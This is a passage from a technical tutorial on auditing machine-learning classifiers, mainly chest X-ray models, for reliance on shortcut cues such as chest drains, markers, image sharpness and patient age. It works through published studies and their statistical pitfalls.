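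The flipped label is weak evidence for any particular cue, because the search continues until some change flips it. The visible change may also come with invisible ones that cause most of the effect. The auditor should therefore reproduce only the visible change on new pictures, without using the audited model to make the edit. For example, she could raise the watermark's opacity in ordinary photo software and measure the effect on the "smiling" score. How often the search picks the watermark doesn't measure reliance either, since the search may pick a weaker cue that is easier to change.

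Adversarial noise can also spoil cue edits if a classifier steers them. The program may produce a pattern that makes the pacemaker detector output "no pacemaker" while the pacemaker is still there. Weng and colleagues report that most of their failed edits occurred because the steering stopped once the detector's output flipped.

### A full protocol in text

The most complete protocol for cue edits, *UNMASK*, comes from text classification. Applied to natural language inference, it has five steps:

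1. The language model GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as rules that a program can check. It proposed 625, of which 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty rules.
2. A statistical test finds patterns that are more common with one label than with the others. The association has to appear again in a separate part of the data. The researchers kept the ten patterns that scored best on strength, frequency and precision.
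3. The screening step checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. All ten patterns passed, so this step excluded nothing.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The rule checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. Rejected rewrites go back to GPT-4o with feedback.
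5. A paired test compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the rewrite. The pattern counts as confirmed if the probability falls significantly and by more than a set minimum.

The researchers tested two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These are four of the ten, with the average change for BERT in percentage points:

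| Pattern | Associated label | Pairs | Change | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradicts | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

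The last pattern had the strongest association with its label in the data, and the researchers conclude that neither model uses it. For BERT, the result is inconclusive and doesn't support this. The average fall was almost as large as for negation, but there were only 27 pairs. Relative to the spread of the individual changes, the effect was slightly larger than for negation (0.32 standard deviations against 0.28). The researchers calculated that a test with so few pairs had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

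A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 of the rewrites and found that the pattern was gone in 98. The correct label stayed the same in 49 of 50 online comments from a second task, but in only 45 of 50 inference examples. In the other five inference examples, the label had shifted towards "neither", for example because the rewrite changed "never" to "rarely".

Errors like these matter because a good classifier should respond to them. If a tenth of the rewrites changed the true label, and the classifier's probability fell by 100 points in each, they would lower the average by 10 points. That is the worst case, and on a more lenient reading the reviewer accepted all 50 inference rewrites. But the confirmed effects were only about 7 to 15 points, so the auditor should repeat the paired test without the doubtful rewrites.

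RoBERTa's results can help rule out altered labels for the patterns confirmed only for BERT, because both models scored the same rewrites. For the pattern with "there" and "no", RoBERTa's probabilities showed almost no consistent change, so altered labels are unlikely to explain the fall in BERT's. This comparison can't rule out altered labels for the six patterns that lowered both models' probabilities. For shared words, separate evidence comes from HANS, a test set designed to catch models that treat shared words as a sign that one sentence implies the other. BERT's accuracy on HANS was about 52%, and RoBERTa's was 74%.

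The researchers also ran the protocol on BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The suspected cues were words such as "terrible" and "superb". The researchers had enough reviews to test five patterns in one collection and eight in another, and confirmed none. The average changes were 0.26 points in the first collection and 0.67 in the second.

They had expected this because such words express the opinion the model is supposed to recognise. However, a rewrite that removes "terrible" has to keep the review negative, perhaps by using "dreadful" instead. A model that relied heavily on "terrible" might give "dreadful" the same score. The result therefore shows that BERT didn't need those particular words, but it may still have used them. The result also suggests that rewriting alone doesn't always change BERT's predictions much, although reviews may be less sensitive to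 rewording than pairs of sentences.

### Several cues in one edit

If a text contains several of the suspected patterns, the *UNMASK* protocol normally removes them together and attributes the whole change to each one. Many patterns occur together. For instance, two long sentences that share more than half their words also share more than two words.

For the task of detecting toxic online comments, the researchers confirmed all ten suspected patterns for both models when they removed the patterns jointly. In a stricter version, GPT-4o removed one pattern and kept the others. Interjections and exclamations then narrowly failed the test for BERT ($p=0.068$), although joint edits had lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points.

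*UNMASK* treats the joint change as an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. This holds only if the patterns push the prediction in the same direction. Suppose a negation raises the probability of "contradicts" by 10 points and shared words lower it by 8. Removing both lowers the probability by only 2 points, and the auditor might wrongly dismiss the negation. She can avoid this by removing each cue separately as well as both together, as in the test for backup cues.

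### Checking the edits

An auditor should check a sample of the edited inputs before she looks at the model's scores, so that the scores can't influence which edits she keeps.

| Question | Check | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cue change? | Use a detector that had no part in steering the edit, and have people inspect a sample | If the cue is still there, a stable score means nothing |
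| Is the label still correct? | Have experts label originals and edits in random order, without knowing which are which | If the edit changed the disease, the score should change |
| Did anything else change? | Measure other tubes, the outline of the lungs and differences outside the edited area | Any of these could have moved the score |
| Does editing itself move the score? | Make control edits that leave the cue in place | Some of the change may have nothing to do with the cue |

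Pérez-García and colleagues measured one kind of off-target change by editing healthy chest X-rays to show fluid in the lungs. The edits weren't supposed to move the edges of the lungs, so a model that outlines lungs should still have matched the original outlines. Its Dice score was 95.5 on the real X-rays, 93.9 after edits with RadEdit and about 80 after edits with LANCE. Fluid makes the edges harder to find, which may explain some of the fall, but both methods added fluid, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

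They also filtered the edits automatically, using a model that represents both X-rays and medical text as lists of numbers. They compared the change in the picture with the change in its description, and discarded the edit if the two changes pointed in sufficiently different directions. The filter can catch edits that didn't follow the prompt, but they warn that it isn't suited to detecting the artefacts that LANCE and DiffEdit leave. The filtering model may also be biased. Auditors who filter should report how many inputs they discard, because their results cover only the inputs for which the edit worked.

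A control edit should go through the same process as the real one. For a diffusion model, that means adding the same amount of noise and redrawing an area of the same size, with the drain protected. Even the protected area may change slightly, because RadEdit edits a compressed version of the X-ray and reconstructs the final picture from it. For text, the control can be a paraphrase that keeps the suspected pattern. The auditor then subtracts the effect of the control edit from the effect of the real edit, as she did with control patches.

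### Editing twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes another correction for the effects of editing. It studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to help train it. To measure how much a feature such as positive sentiment affects the score, researchers can have a language model rewrite positive answers as negative ones and compare the scores. But the rewriter also tends to fix spelling mistakes and tidy the formatting, which may change the score too.

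They therefore rewrite each answer twice, first to remove the feature and then to restore it. They compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so the rewriter has tidied both texts being compared.

Suppose the method is applied to an X-ray with a drain:

| Version | Probability of pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 |
| Drain removed | 0.50 |
| Drain removed, then added again | 0.70 |

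The score is 0.80 for the original, 0.50 with the drain edited out, and 0.70 with the drain put back. An ordinary removal test compares the first two scores and gives an effect of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. But putting the drain back doesn't restore the score to 0.80, so editing seems to have lowered it by 0.10 for other reasons. Comparing the two edited versions gives an effect of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

The algebra shows what this requires. Let $c$ be the effect of the drain, $a$ the part of the score that the edits leave alone, and $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ the contribution of everything else that editing can change, in the original and after one and two edits:

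$$f(x)=a+c+u_0,\qquad f(x^{\text{off}})=a+u_1,\qquad f(x^{\text{off, on}})=a+c+u_2$$

The ordinary test measures $c+u_0-u_1$, while comparing the two edited versions measures $c+u_2-u_1$. The second measurement equals $c$ on average if $u_1$ and $u_2$ have the same average.

Reber and colleagues prove that their method works if the off-target changes don't depend on whether the edit removes or restores the feature, and if the effects of those changes and of the feature on the score add together. They present these conditions as sufficient and don't claim that every rewriter and reward model meets them.

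Spelling fits the first assumption well. The first rewrite corrects the mistakes and leaves none for the second, so both versions are equally well spelled. Image damage, however, may build up with each edit. Suppose each edit of the X-ray blurs it a little and lowers the score by 0.05. The same three numbers then imply that the drain's true effect is 0.25, which the single edit overestimates at 0.30 and the double edit underestimates at 0.20.

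A control edit can help the auditor decide between these explanations. She can redraw the original X-ray once and keep the drain. The score should then be 0.70 if the first edit does all the damage and 0.75 if each edit does half. She should also compare the new drain with the old one. If the generator draws it fainter or in a less typical place, the score may stay low because the restored cue is weaker.

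The method can also start with inputs that lack the cue. The auditor adds a drain, removes it again and compares the two edited versions. Like a transplant test, this measures how a drain affects the model's output for patients who don't have one.

### Generators that learned the same association

A diffusion model trained on hospital X-rays learns which features occur together, just as the audited classifier does. When LANCE edited out a pneumothorax, it removed the drain too. The reverse would be worse for an audit of drains, because if the generator also makes the lung look healthy when it removes a drain, the classifier's pneumothorax score will fall even if the classifier has never used drains.

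Editing twice doesn't correct this. Suppose a model relies only on the pneumothorax and gives an X-ray a probability of 0.90. When the generator removes the drain, it also removes the pneumothorax, and the probability falls to 0.20. When the auditor adds the drain again, the generator draws a new pneumothorax too, and the probability rises to 0.85. The double edit gives an effect of 0.65, although the true effect of the drain is zero. The first assumption fails here because the off-target change depends on the direction of the edit. A control edit that keeps the drain wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the generator would leave the pneumothorax in place. An expert who checked the labels would notice the problem, and a comparison model that doesn't use drains would also reveal it by showing the same large fall.

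Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training their cue detectors for medical images only on patients with the disease. The detector then can't use the disease to tell whether the cue is present, so it is less likely to steer the edit towards changing both. But the diffusion model that draws the new pixels may still have learned the association between the cue and the disease, which the researchers list as an important limitation.

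A keep mask over the pneumothorax would protect it while the generator removes the drain. But Pérez-García and colleagues assume that associated features mostly occupy different parts of the image, and a drain may cross the edge of the collapsed lung. Where the two overlap, the auditor has to either leave part of the drain or let the generator redraw part of the lung's edge.

She can avoid the overlap by starting with X-rays of patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, such as the 627 in Rudolph and colleagues' collection. The generator then has no pneumothorax to remove by mistake.

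## Cues that cannot be cut out of the input

An auditor can edit the strip of an X-ray that contains a chest drain, but other cues are spread over the whole image, with no single region to mask or transplant. A scanner affects the sharpness and contrast of every region, and a patient's age can show in the heart, bones and soft tissue at once. Many studies of such cues therefore show only that the information is present, which is much easier than showing that a model relies on it.

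### Detectors for sharpness and contrast

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained networks to each detect a single cue of this kind. They took 46,894 chest X-rays without signs of disease, split them at random into two halves and altered the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart had to use sharpness, because it could not use signs of disease. They trained contrast detectors in the same way.

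Each detector then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system. The infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same months, so their X-rays shouldn't differ in sharpness or contrast. The first test was therefore whether the detector's AUROC was close to 0.5, and across five network designs it was between 0.47 and 0.56. For the second test, the researchers altered the X-rays of one class, and every detector separated the classes perfectly.

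They then ran the detectors on other collections of COVID-19 X-rays. These are the AUROCs for one network design:

| Collection | Sharpness detector | Contrast detector |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Ford (first test) | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

In COVIDx, a public collection, sharpness and contrast are clearly associated with the diagnosis. The values in the last three rows differ from 0.5 by no more than the value for the Henry Ford images does, so these small differences mean little.

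This establishes only the first of the four claims about the copyright tag, that it is associated with the label in the data. To see whether the association matters, Zhang and colleagues trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. The COVIDx classifier had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out COVIDx images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three outside collections. The Henry Ford classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on Henry Ford images and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside collections.

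Reliance on sharpness and contrast would produce this pattern, but the training sets also differ in their patients, hospitals and image processing. A collection in which sharpness predicts the diagnosis may well contain other unintended cues, and the perfect score suggests that the classifier used more information than either detector did.

These two cues can be tested more directly, because software can adjust them across the whole picture. An auditor could apply the detectors' training adjustment to X-rays of uninfected patients and check whether the COVIDx classifier's COVID-19 score rises. The Henry Ford classifier could serve as the comparison model.

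The detectors can also help check generative edits. Zhang and colleagues ran them on a mixture of real X-rays and synthetic ones from RoentGen, a model that generates X-rays from text prompts. The contrast detector's AUROC was 0.05, so it separated real from synthetic images almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. An edit that looks convincing could therefore still change the contrast of the whole image.

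### Beans, beer and knees

A simple filter can't change a cue like a patient's age in an image, so researchers often begin by testing what a network can predict from the images. Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, had more than 25,000 knee X-rays from an arthritis study and trained ordinary ResNet18s to predict from such images whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Medical Independent (2025) gives the AUROCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

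Models have predicted from knee X-rays whether people eat beans or drink beer. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the researchers ruled out both chance and a hidden truth about diet. They blame confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site. In an earlier paper from the group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinical centre from knee X-rays with over 95% accuracy. If people eat differently in different cities, recognising the centre helps to predict their diet.

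According to the formula for ranking patients by a single yes-or-no cue, a network would reach 0.63 only if the cue were 26 percentage points more common among people who avoid beans than among the rest. For beer, the difference would have to be 46 points. One clinic is unlikely to account for that much, so the networks probably combined several weaker cues. Dartmouth Health, which led the study, says that attempts to remove the confounders had only marginal success, and that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

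But these networks learned to predict beans and beer because the researchers trained them to. A network trained to diagnose arthritis on the same images might ignore the clinic, particularly if arthritis is equally common at every clinic. The experiment shows only that the images contain the information and that a standard network can extract it.

### Information a model holds but may not use

Researchers can get stronger evidence by checking whether the diagnostic model itself encodes a cue such as the patient's sex. As in the copyright tag example, they train a small classifier on the model's internal numbers, here by replacing the last layer and training only the new one to predict sex. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that this classifier must succeed if the model uses sex, but that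 its success doesn't prove the model does.

Suppose a model's last layer receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes the disease score as $x_1+x_2$. Suppose also that $x_1-x_2$ is positive for men and negative for women. A new layer that subtracts the numbers will identify every patient's sex. But the original layer adds them, and the difference can change without changing the sum, so the model encodes sex perfectly without relying on it to compute the score.

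High scores on this test are common. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, a 2026 study of privacy, reports AUROCs of 0.90, 0.78 and 1.00 for reading age, race and sex from the internal numbers of RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects over twenty methods for finding shortcuts in a model's internal numbers and benchmarks thirteen of them. Three of the thirteen flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that had none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms in that benchmark. But the framework defines a shortcut as information about an attribute that remains once the true label is known, so the toy model would count as having one.

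Different error rates for different groups are also ambiguous. On the CheXpert collection, Glocker and colleagues' model wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% of Black patients who had a finding, compared with 20% of all patients who had one. When they resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease rates, the figure for Black patients fell to 20%. But after resampling, the model still detected only 72% of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients, compared with 78% in White patients. That gap could come from reliance on race or from something else that differs between the groups.

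### Retraining without the association

An auditor who can train models can go beyond detection by training several on the original data and several on a version in which the cue is equally common in both classes. Within each set of models, she changes only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. She then tests all the models on the same images. Models trained in the same way can behave quite differently, so a difference between the sets counts as evidence only if it is large compared with the variation between seeds.

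Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied the link between age and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in ChestX-ray14. Patients with an effusion were 51.3 years old on average and the others 48.2. They left out selected X-rays to make a biased dataset with an average age gap of 11.2 years and a balanced one with roughly matching ages.

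They measured how much each model's errors depended on age. Among patients with an effusion, they fitted a curve (a logistic regression) for the chance of detection at each age, and among the others they did the same for the chance of a false alarm. With $\beta_1$ and $\beta_0$ as the two slopes, the measure is

$$s=\frac{|\beta_1|+|\beta_0|}{2}$$

A value of zero means no steady trend with age. Brown and colleagues convert $s$ into a disparity per decade with $e^{10s}$, so $s = 0.01$ corresponds to about 10.5%.

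The most informative comparison is between models that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years when a new last layer predicted the patient's age. Those trained on the biased data had an average $s$ of 0.0384, or 47% per decade. Those trained on the balanced data had an average of 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade, and the two ranges were far apart. How well a model encoded age therefore didn't show how much its errors depended on age. However, the datasets had different numbers of test X-rays, so the models may not have been evaluated on identical test sets.

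Such a comparison shows whether a training procedure, applied to these data, produces models that pick up the association, but it doesn't examine the model under audit. If that model came from the same procedure and every seed gave the same result, the auditor has good reason to expect the same of it. If only two seeds in five produced models that picked up the association, she doesn't know whether hers did. She can't use this test on a model bought from a company that won't share its training data.

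Retraining results are also harder to interpret when the auditor removes a cue from the images instead of balancing it. The knee study found that suppressing one confounder may leave others for the network to learn, so an unchanged score doesn't mean that the first cue was irrelevant. A correction that works on one dataset may also fail on another. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* found that five existing remedies could close gaps between demographic groups on the original data, but that the improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals.

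### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Balancing changes the data. Brown and colleagues' main method, shortcut testing, keeps the data and changes how much the model encodes about the attribute. For age and effusion it works as follows:

1. Establish the possible range. A network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the average age every time was wrong by 13.6. The ordinary effusion model fell between the two, at 11.9.
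2. Add a second output that predicts age, and train the shared layers on both tasks.
3. Vary the influence of the age task. If $g_{\text{disease}}$ and $g_{\text{age}}$ are the adjustments that each task calls for in the shared layers, the training procedure applies $g_{\text{disease}}+\lambda g_{\text{age}}$. A positive $\lambda$ makes the layers encode age more strongly, while a negative one pushes age information out.
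4. Train a model for each of 25 values of $\lambda$ with five seeds, which gives 125 models.
5. For every model, freeze the shared layers, measure how well a new last layer predicts age, and compute $s$.
6. Discard models with an AUROC below 0.8 for the disease, and calculate the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and $s$.

A negative correlation means that models that encode less information about age treat ages more equally. Brown and colleagues take this correlation as the sign of a shortcut.

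| Training data for effusion | Age gap between classes | Rank correlation | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | Roughly none | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The balanced row works as a control. Forcing age information out of a network could damage it in other ways, and a damaged network might make errors that depend less on age. If such damage explained the correlations, they should have appeared with the balanced data too.

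The method gave a different result for acne, in a model that classifies photographs of skin conditions. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger than the others on average, the model encoded age strongly, and its errors varied with age by up to 53% per decade. Yet the correlation was −0.177 with a $p$ of 0.075, and the researchers conclude that a shortcut doesn't appear to be the cause. That seems too confident, and it would be fairer to say that the test didn't show a shortcut. The correlation is almost as large as the −0.224 that they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and with roughly a hundred models behind each figure, such a small difference could easily be chance.

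Brown and colleagues say that their test detects whether a shortcut is present in the training set-up and doesn't measure its strength. Their definition of a shortcut is also narrower than reliance, so a model could rely on age and still pass the test. Because age can be real evidence about a disease, they count its effect as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

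*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues that encoding of age, race and sex leads to gaps between groups. Shortcut testing supports this for some combinations of data and task. For race and enlarged hearts on CheXpert, for example, stronger encoding went with larger gaps (a correlation of 0.469). The claim does not hold as a general rule, because the balanced effusion data are a counterexample.

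### Deleting a direction

Both kinds of retraining produce new models. With access to the internal numbers of the model under audit, the auditor can intervene on it directly. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that reaches the last layer, and let the score be $f=w\cdot h+b$. She finds a direction $v$, of length 1, along which $h$ differs between older and younger patients, and moves every patient to the average position $\mu$ along it:

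$$h'=h-\left[v\cdot(h-\mu)\right]v$$

The score changes by

$$f(h)-f(h')=\left[v\cdot(h-\mu)\right](w\cdot v)$$

The bracketed term is how far this patient lies from the average along the age direction, and $w\cdot v$ is how much weight the model gives that direction. If the weight is zero, deleting the direction does not change the output, however well the direction encodes age. The test checks whether this model's output depends on the component along $v$.

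The direction $v$ may capture more than age. Suppose a model detects enlarged hearts from heart size alone. One internal number records heart size and another records wear in the spine, and both average 0 in younger patients and 1 in older ones. The direction from the average younger patient to the average older one weights both numbers equally. If half the patients are older, deleting this direction moves the average younger patient's score from 0 to 0.5 and the average older patient's from 1 to 0.5. The auditor would conclude that the model relies on age, although it used only heart size. If she instead finds the direction by comparing older and younger patients with hearts of the same size, it involves only the spine number, and deleting it changes no score.

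*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes methods such as LEACE, which changes a model's internal numbers as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can recover a chosen attribute. It also cites earlier findings that such methods remove information the task needs. In *MANCE* (2026), the researchers erase one attribute, then test whether the five attributes most correlated with it and the five least correlated survive. The most correlated attributes are hard to preserve when the erased attribute is "male", because they partly stand in for it. An auditor could similarly check whether heart size is still readable after she deletes age.

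In the largest recent application to X-rays, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed 24 patient attributes, one at a time, from the internal numbers that six foundation models produced for 230,697 X-rays. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of those numbers that a linear formula could predict from it. They then retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

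| Attribute | AUROC for reading it from the model | Average fall after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to read contributed almost nothing, while a harder one contributed the most. How strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in the patient records explained about half of the variation in the falls. The attributes ranked in nearly the same order in all six models, which suggests the ranking comes mainly from the data.

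Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so they measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained without the attribute's linear signal. The original classifier may have used that signal, and the new one may have found a substitute. AUROC may also fall only slightly because changes in individual scores cancel out. An auditor can test reliance by keeping the original classifier and recording each patient's score before and after the signal is removed.

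Correlated attributes also make these results harder to interpret. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered performance by 0.026, about 44% less than the sum of the drops from removing each one separately, so the three share much of their signal. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their measure as an association and don't claim that the models use heart failure as such.

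Linear removal also leaves nonlinear traces. A small neural network could still predict sex and race from the altered numbers, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. When the researchers erased five of the attributes with a nonlinear method, the order of importance stayed the same, and sex and race still had the smallest effects, though not quite zero. A last layer that only adds up weighted numbers can't exploit nonlinear traces, but earlier layers can. A network might, for example, use the sharpness of an image early on to interpret a shadow in the lung, and carry forward only the interpretation. Deleting a sharpness direction just before the output would then have no effect. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to identify the layers where a shortcut appears, which could help an auditor decide where to intervene.

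## Which combinations of tests establish reliance

Each test so far leaves open some explanation other than reliance, so an auditor has to combine several. A combination adds less evidence if all its tests could be wrong for the same reason.

### An audit of COVID-19 detectors

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee combined most of these tests in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Many teams had built networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. The teams had taken positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis.

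The researchers rebuilt a typical network of this kind. Their Dataset I combined the X-rays of ChestX-ray14, all negative, with 408 from GitHub-COVID, a collection that came largely from figures in scientific papers. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, because both of its sources were in the Valencia region of Spain. One hospital supplied 96,270 negative X-rays, and several hospitals supplied 1,596 positive ones. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUROCs:

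| Trained on | Tested on new X-rays from the same dataset | Tested on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The researchers describe this as losing half the performance. Guessing scores 0.5, so the Dataset I networks started 0.492 above guessing and lost 0.232 of that, or 47%. The Dataset II networks lost 60%. The drop rules out the idea that the networks had learned only signs of COVID-19 that look the same everywhere. It doesn't identify a cue, because the two datasets differ in many ways and the researchers had no control site.

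The researchers also checked two other explanations. One was that large networks are especially prone to learning quirks of their data. Two simpler models and a version of the network with a single output had external AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.74, so none transferred better. The other was a difference in labelling. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive X-rays may show no sign of disease, while a positive X-ray in a scientific paper probably does. The researchers retrained the Dataset II networks, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The external AUROC was 0.74, still far below the 0.973 on new X-rays from Dataset II.

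These checks make network size and that labelling difference unlikely causes, but they don't cover differences in severity, scanners or image processing, such as the sharpness and contrast cues that Zhang and colleagues found in COVIDx.

Heatmaps then suggested specific cues to test. They often highlighted the letters that mark left and right, as well as arrows, image borders and the shoulder region.

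The researchers next trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. In a GAN, one part alters images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves against the other. The GANs changed the markers and borders, but they also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudy lungs are a real sign of the disease. On the altered X-rays, still with their original labels, the classifiers' AUROCs fell from 0.99 to 0.14 and 0.11. Simple damage to the images would push the AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it, so the GANs had changed features that the classifiers used. But they changed lungs and markers together, so this step can't show how much each contributed.

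### Swapped markers and raised shoulders

The most direct evidence comes from editing X-rays by hand. The researchers swapped the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray and, as a control, swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They also noticed that shoulders tend to appear at the upper border in positive X-rays and slightly lower in negative ones, so they copied the shoulder region of two negative X-rays into the top corners. They placed random patches in the same corners as controls.

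| Edit | Log-odds of COVID-19 before | After | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders raised, one negative X-ray | −11.24 | −4.77 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders raised, another negative X-ray | −8.75 | −3.33 | 6 of 1,000 |

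The last column follows from the published p-values. If $r$ out of $n$ random patches had a larger effect, the p-value is $(r+1)/(n+1)$, so a p-value of 0.005 means that $r$ was 4.

In the negative X-ray, the new marker raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 0.5. In the positive one, the probability fell only from 0.99995 to 0.987.

The small p-values come from comparing the marker with other patches in the same X-rays, so they are good evidence that the marker had an unusually large effect in that pair. Testing another 10,000 patches would not show what happens in a third X-ray. When DeGrave and colleagues took another pair and swapped markers that the heatmaps had not highlighted, the scores moved by less than 0.1, no more than would be expected from swapping random patches. The networks' dependence on markers therefore varied between X-rays.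 The heatmaps highlighted the markers only in the pair where they mattered, which is some evidence that heatmaps are useful, though two pairs are very few.

The swap also combines removal and transplant, since each X-ray lost its own marker and gained another. Both scores moved towards the middle, which could also happen if the edit destroyed useful evidence. The random patches are the evidence against that explanation, but most of them probably contained no bright lettering, so swapping markers between two negative X-rays would have been a stricter control.

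In a news item from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek warns that a system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only with many. The same caution applies to testing only a few edits. The X-rays and code are public, so anyone could repeat the swap on hundreds of pairs.

### Most of the performance?

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance comes from genuine signs of COVID-19. They attribute the half of performance lost on external data to cues that don't carry over to that data. They argue that some of the remaining half may come from cues that carry over but aren't signs of the disease, such as the patient's sex, the X-ray view and the position of the shoulders. They show that networks can detect sex and view in X-rays from an unfamiliar site with AUROCs of at least 0.949.

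However, detecting a cue helps at another site only if its association with the diagnosis has the same direction there. The preprint's own summary of the collections allows a rough check:

| | Dataset I, negative source | Dataset I, positive source | Dataset II, negative source | Dataset II, positive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| Front-to-back view | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
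| Average age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

Men are more common in the positive source in both datasets, by 7.7 percentage points. Ranking patients by sex alone would therefore give an AUROC of only 0.54. The associations with view and age reverse between the datasets. For example, a network that learned from Dataset I to treat the front-to-back view as a sign of no COVID-19 would do worse on Dataset II because of it. View and age could therefore explain part of the drop, but they can't have raised the external scores. These figures are approximate because about a quarter of the GitHub-COVID X-rays show patients without COVID-19.

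Shoulder position remains a good candidate because it differs in the same direction in both datasets, but nobody has measured how much of the external score it explains. A lower score is also uncertain evidence of a shortcut, since unfamiliar scanners and processing can lower it too. And it may not be possible to assign each feature a separate share of the performance, because a network that can use either a marker or cloudy lungs may do equally well with only one of them.

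The audit establishes that the networks' output depended heavily on markers in at least one pair of X-rays. The drop in performance on external data and the GAN results make it very likely that the networks learned dataset-specific features more generally. It is plausible but unproven that most of their performance comes from shortcuts. To test this, the researchers could have given every X-ray in the external set the same markers, borders and framing and measured the AUROC again. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models. This makes it less likely that the findings were a fluke of one training run, but it doesn't show how much of the performance comes from signs of disease and how much from shortcuts.

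### Tests against rival explanations

The table below grades the main tests against five rival explanations. The grades are a proposal based on how the tests work, not a published standard. "Excluded" means the design rules out the explanation, "reduced" means a control measures or limits its effect, and "open" means it could account for the whole result.

| Test | Editing artefact | Lost true signal | Severity or another companion of the cue | Other site differences | Sensitivity to odd inputs |
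|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified comparison at one site | Excluded | Excluded | Open | Reduced | Excluded |
| Stratified comparison, matched on severity | Excluded | Excluded | Reduced | Reduced | Excluded |
| External test | Excluded | Excluded | Open | Open | Open |
| External test with a predicted drop and a control site | Excluded | Excluded | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Removal | Open | Open | Excluded | Excluded | Open |
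| Removal with control edits | Reduced | Open | Excluded | Excluded | Reduced |
| Removal with control edits and a comparison model | Reduced | Reduced | Excluded | Excluded | Reduced |
| Transplant | Open | Open | Excluded | Excluded | Open |
| Transplant with an unrelated object as control | Reduced | Reduced | Excluded | Excluded | Reduced |
| Generative edit with control edits | Reduced | Open | Open | Excluded | Reduced |

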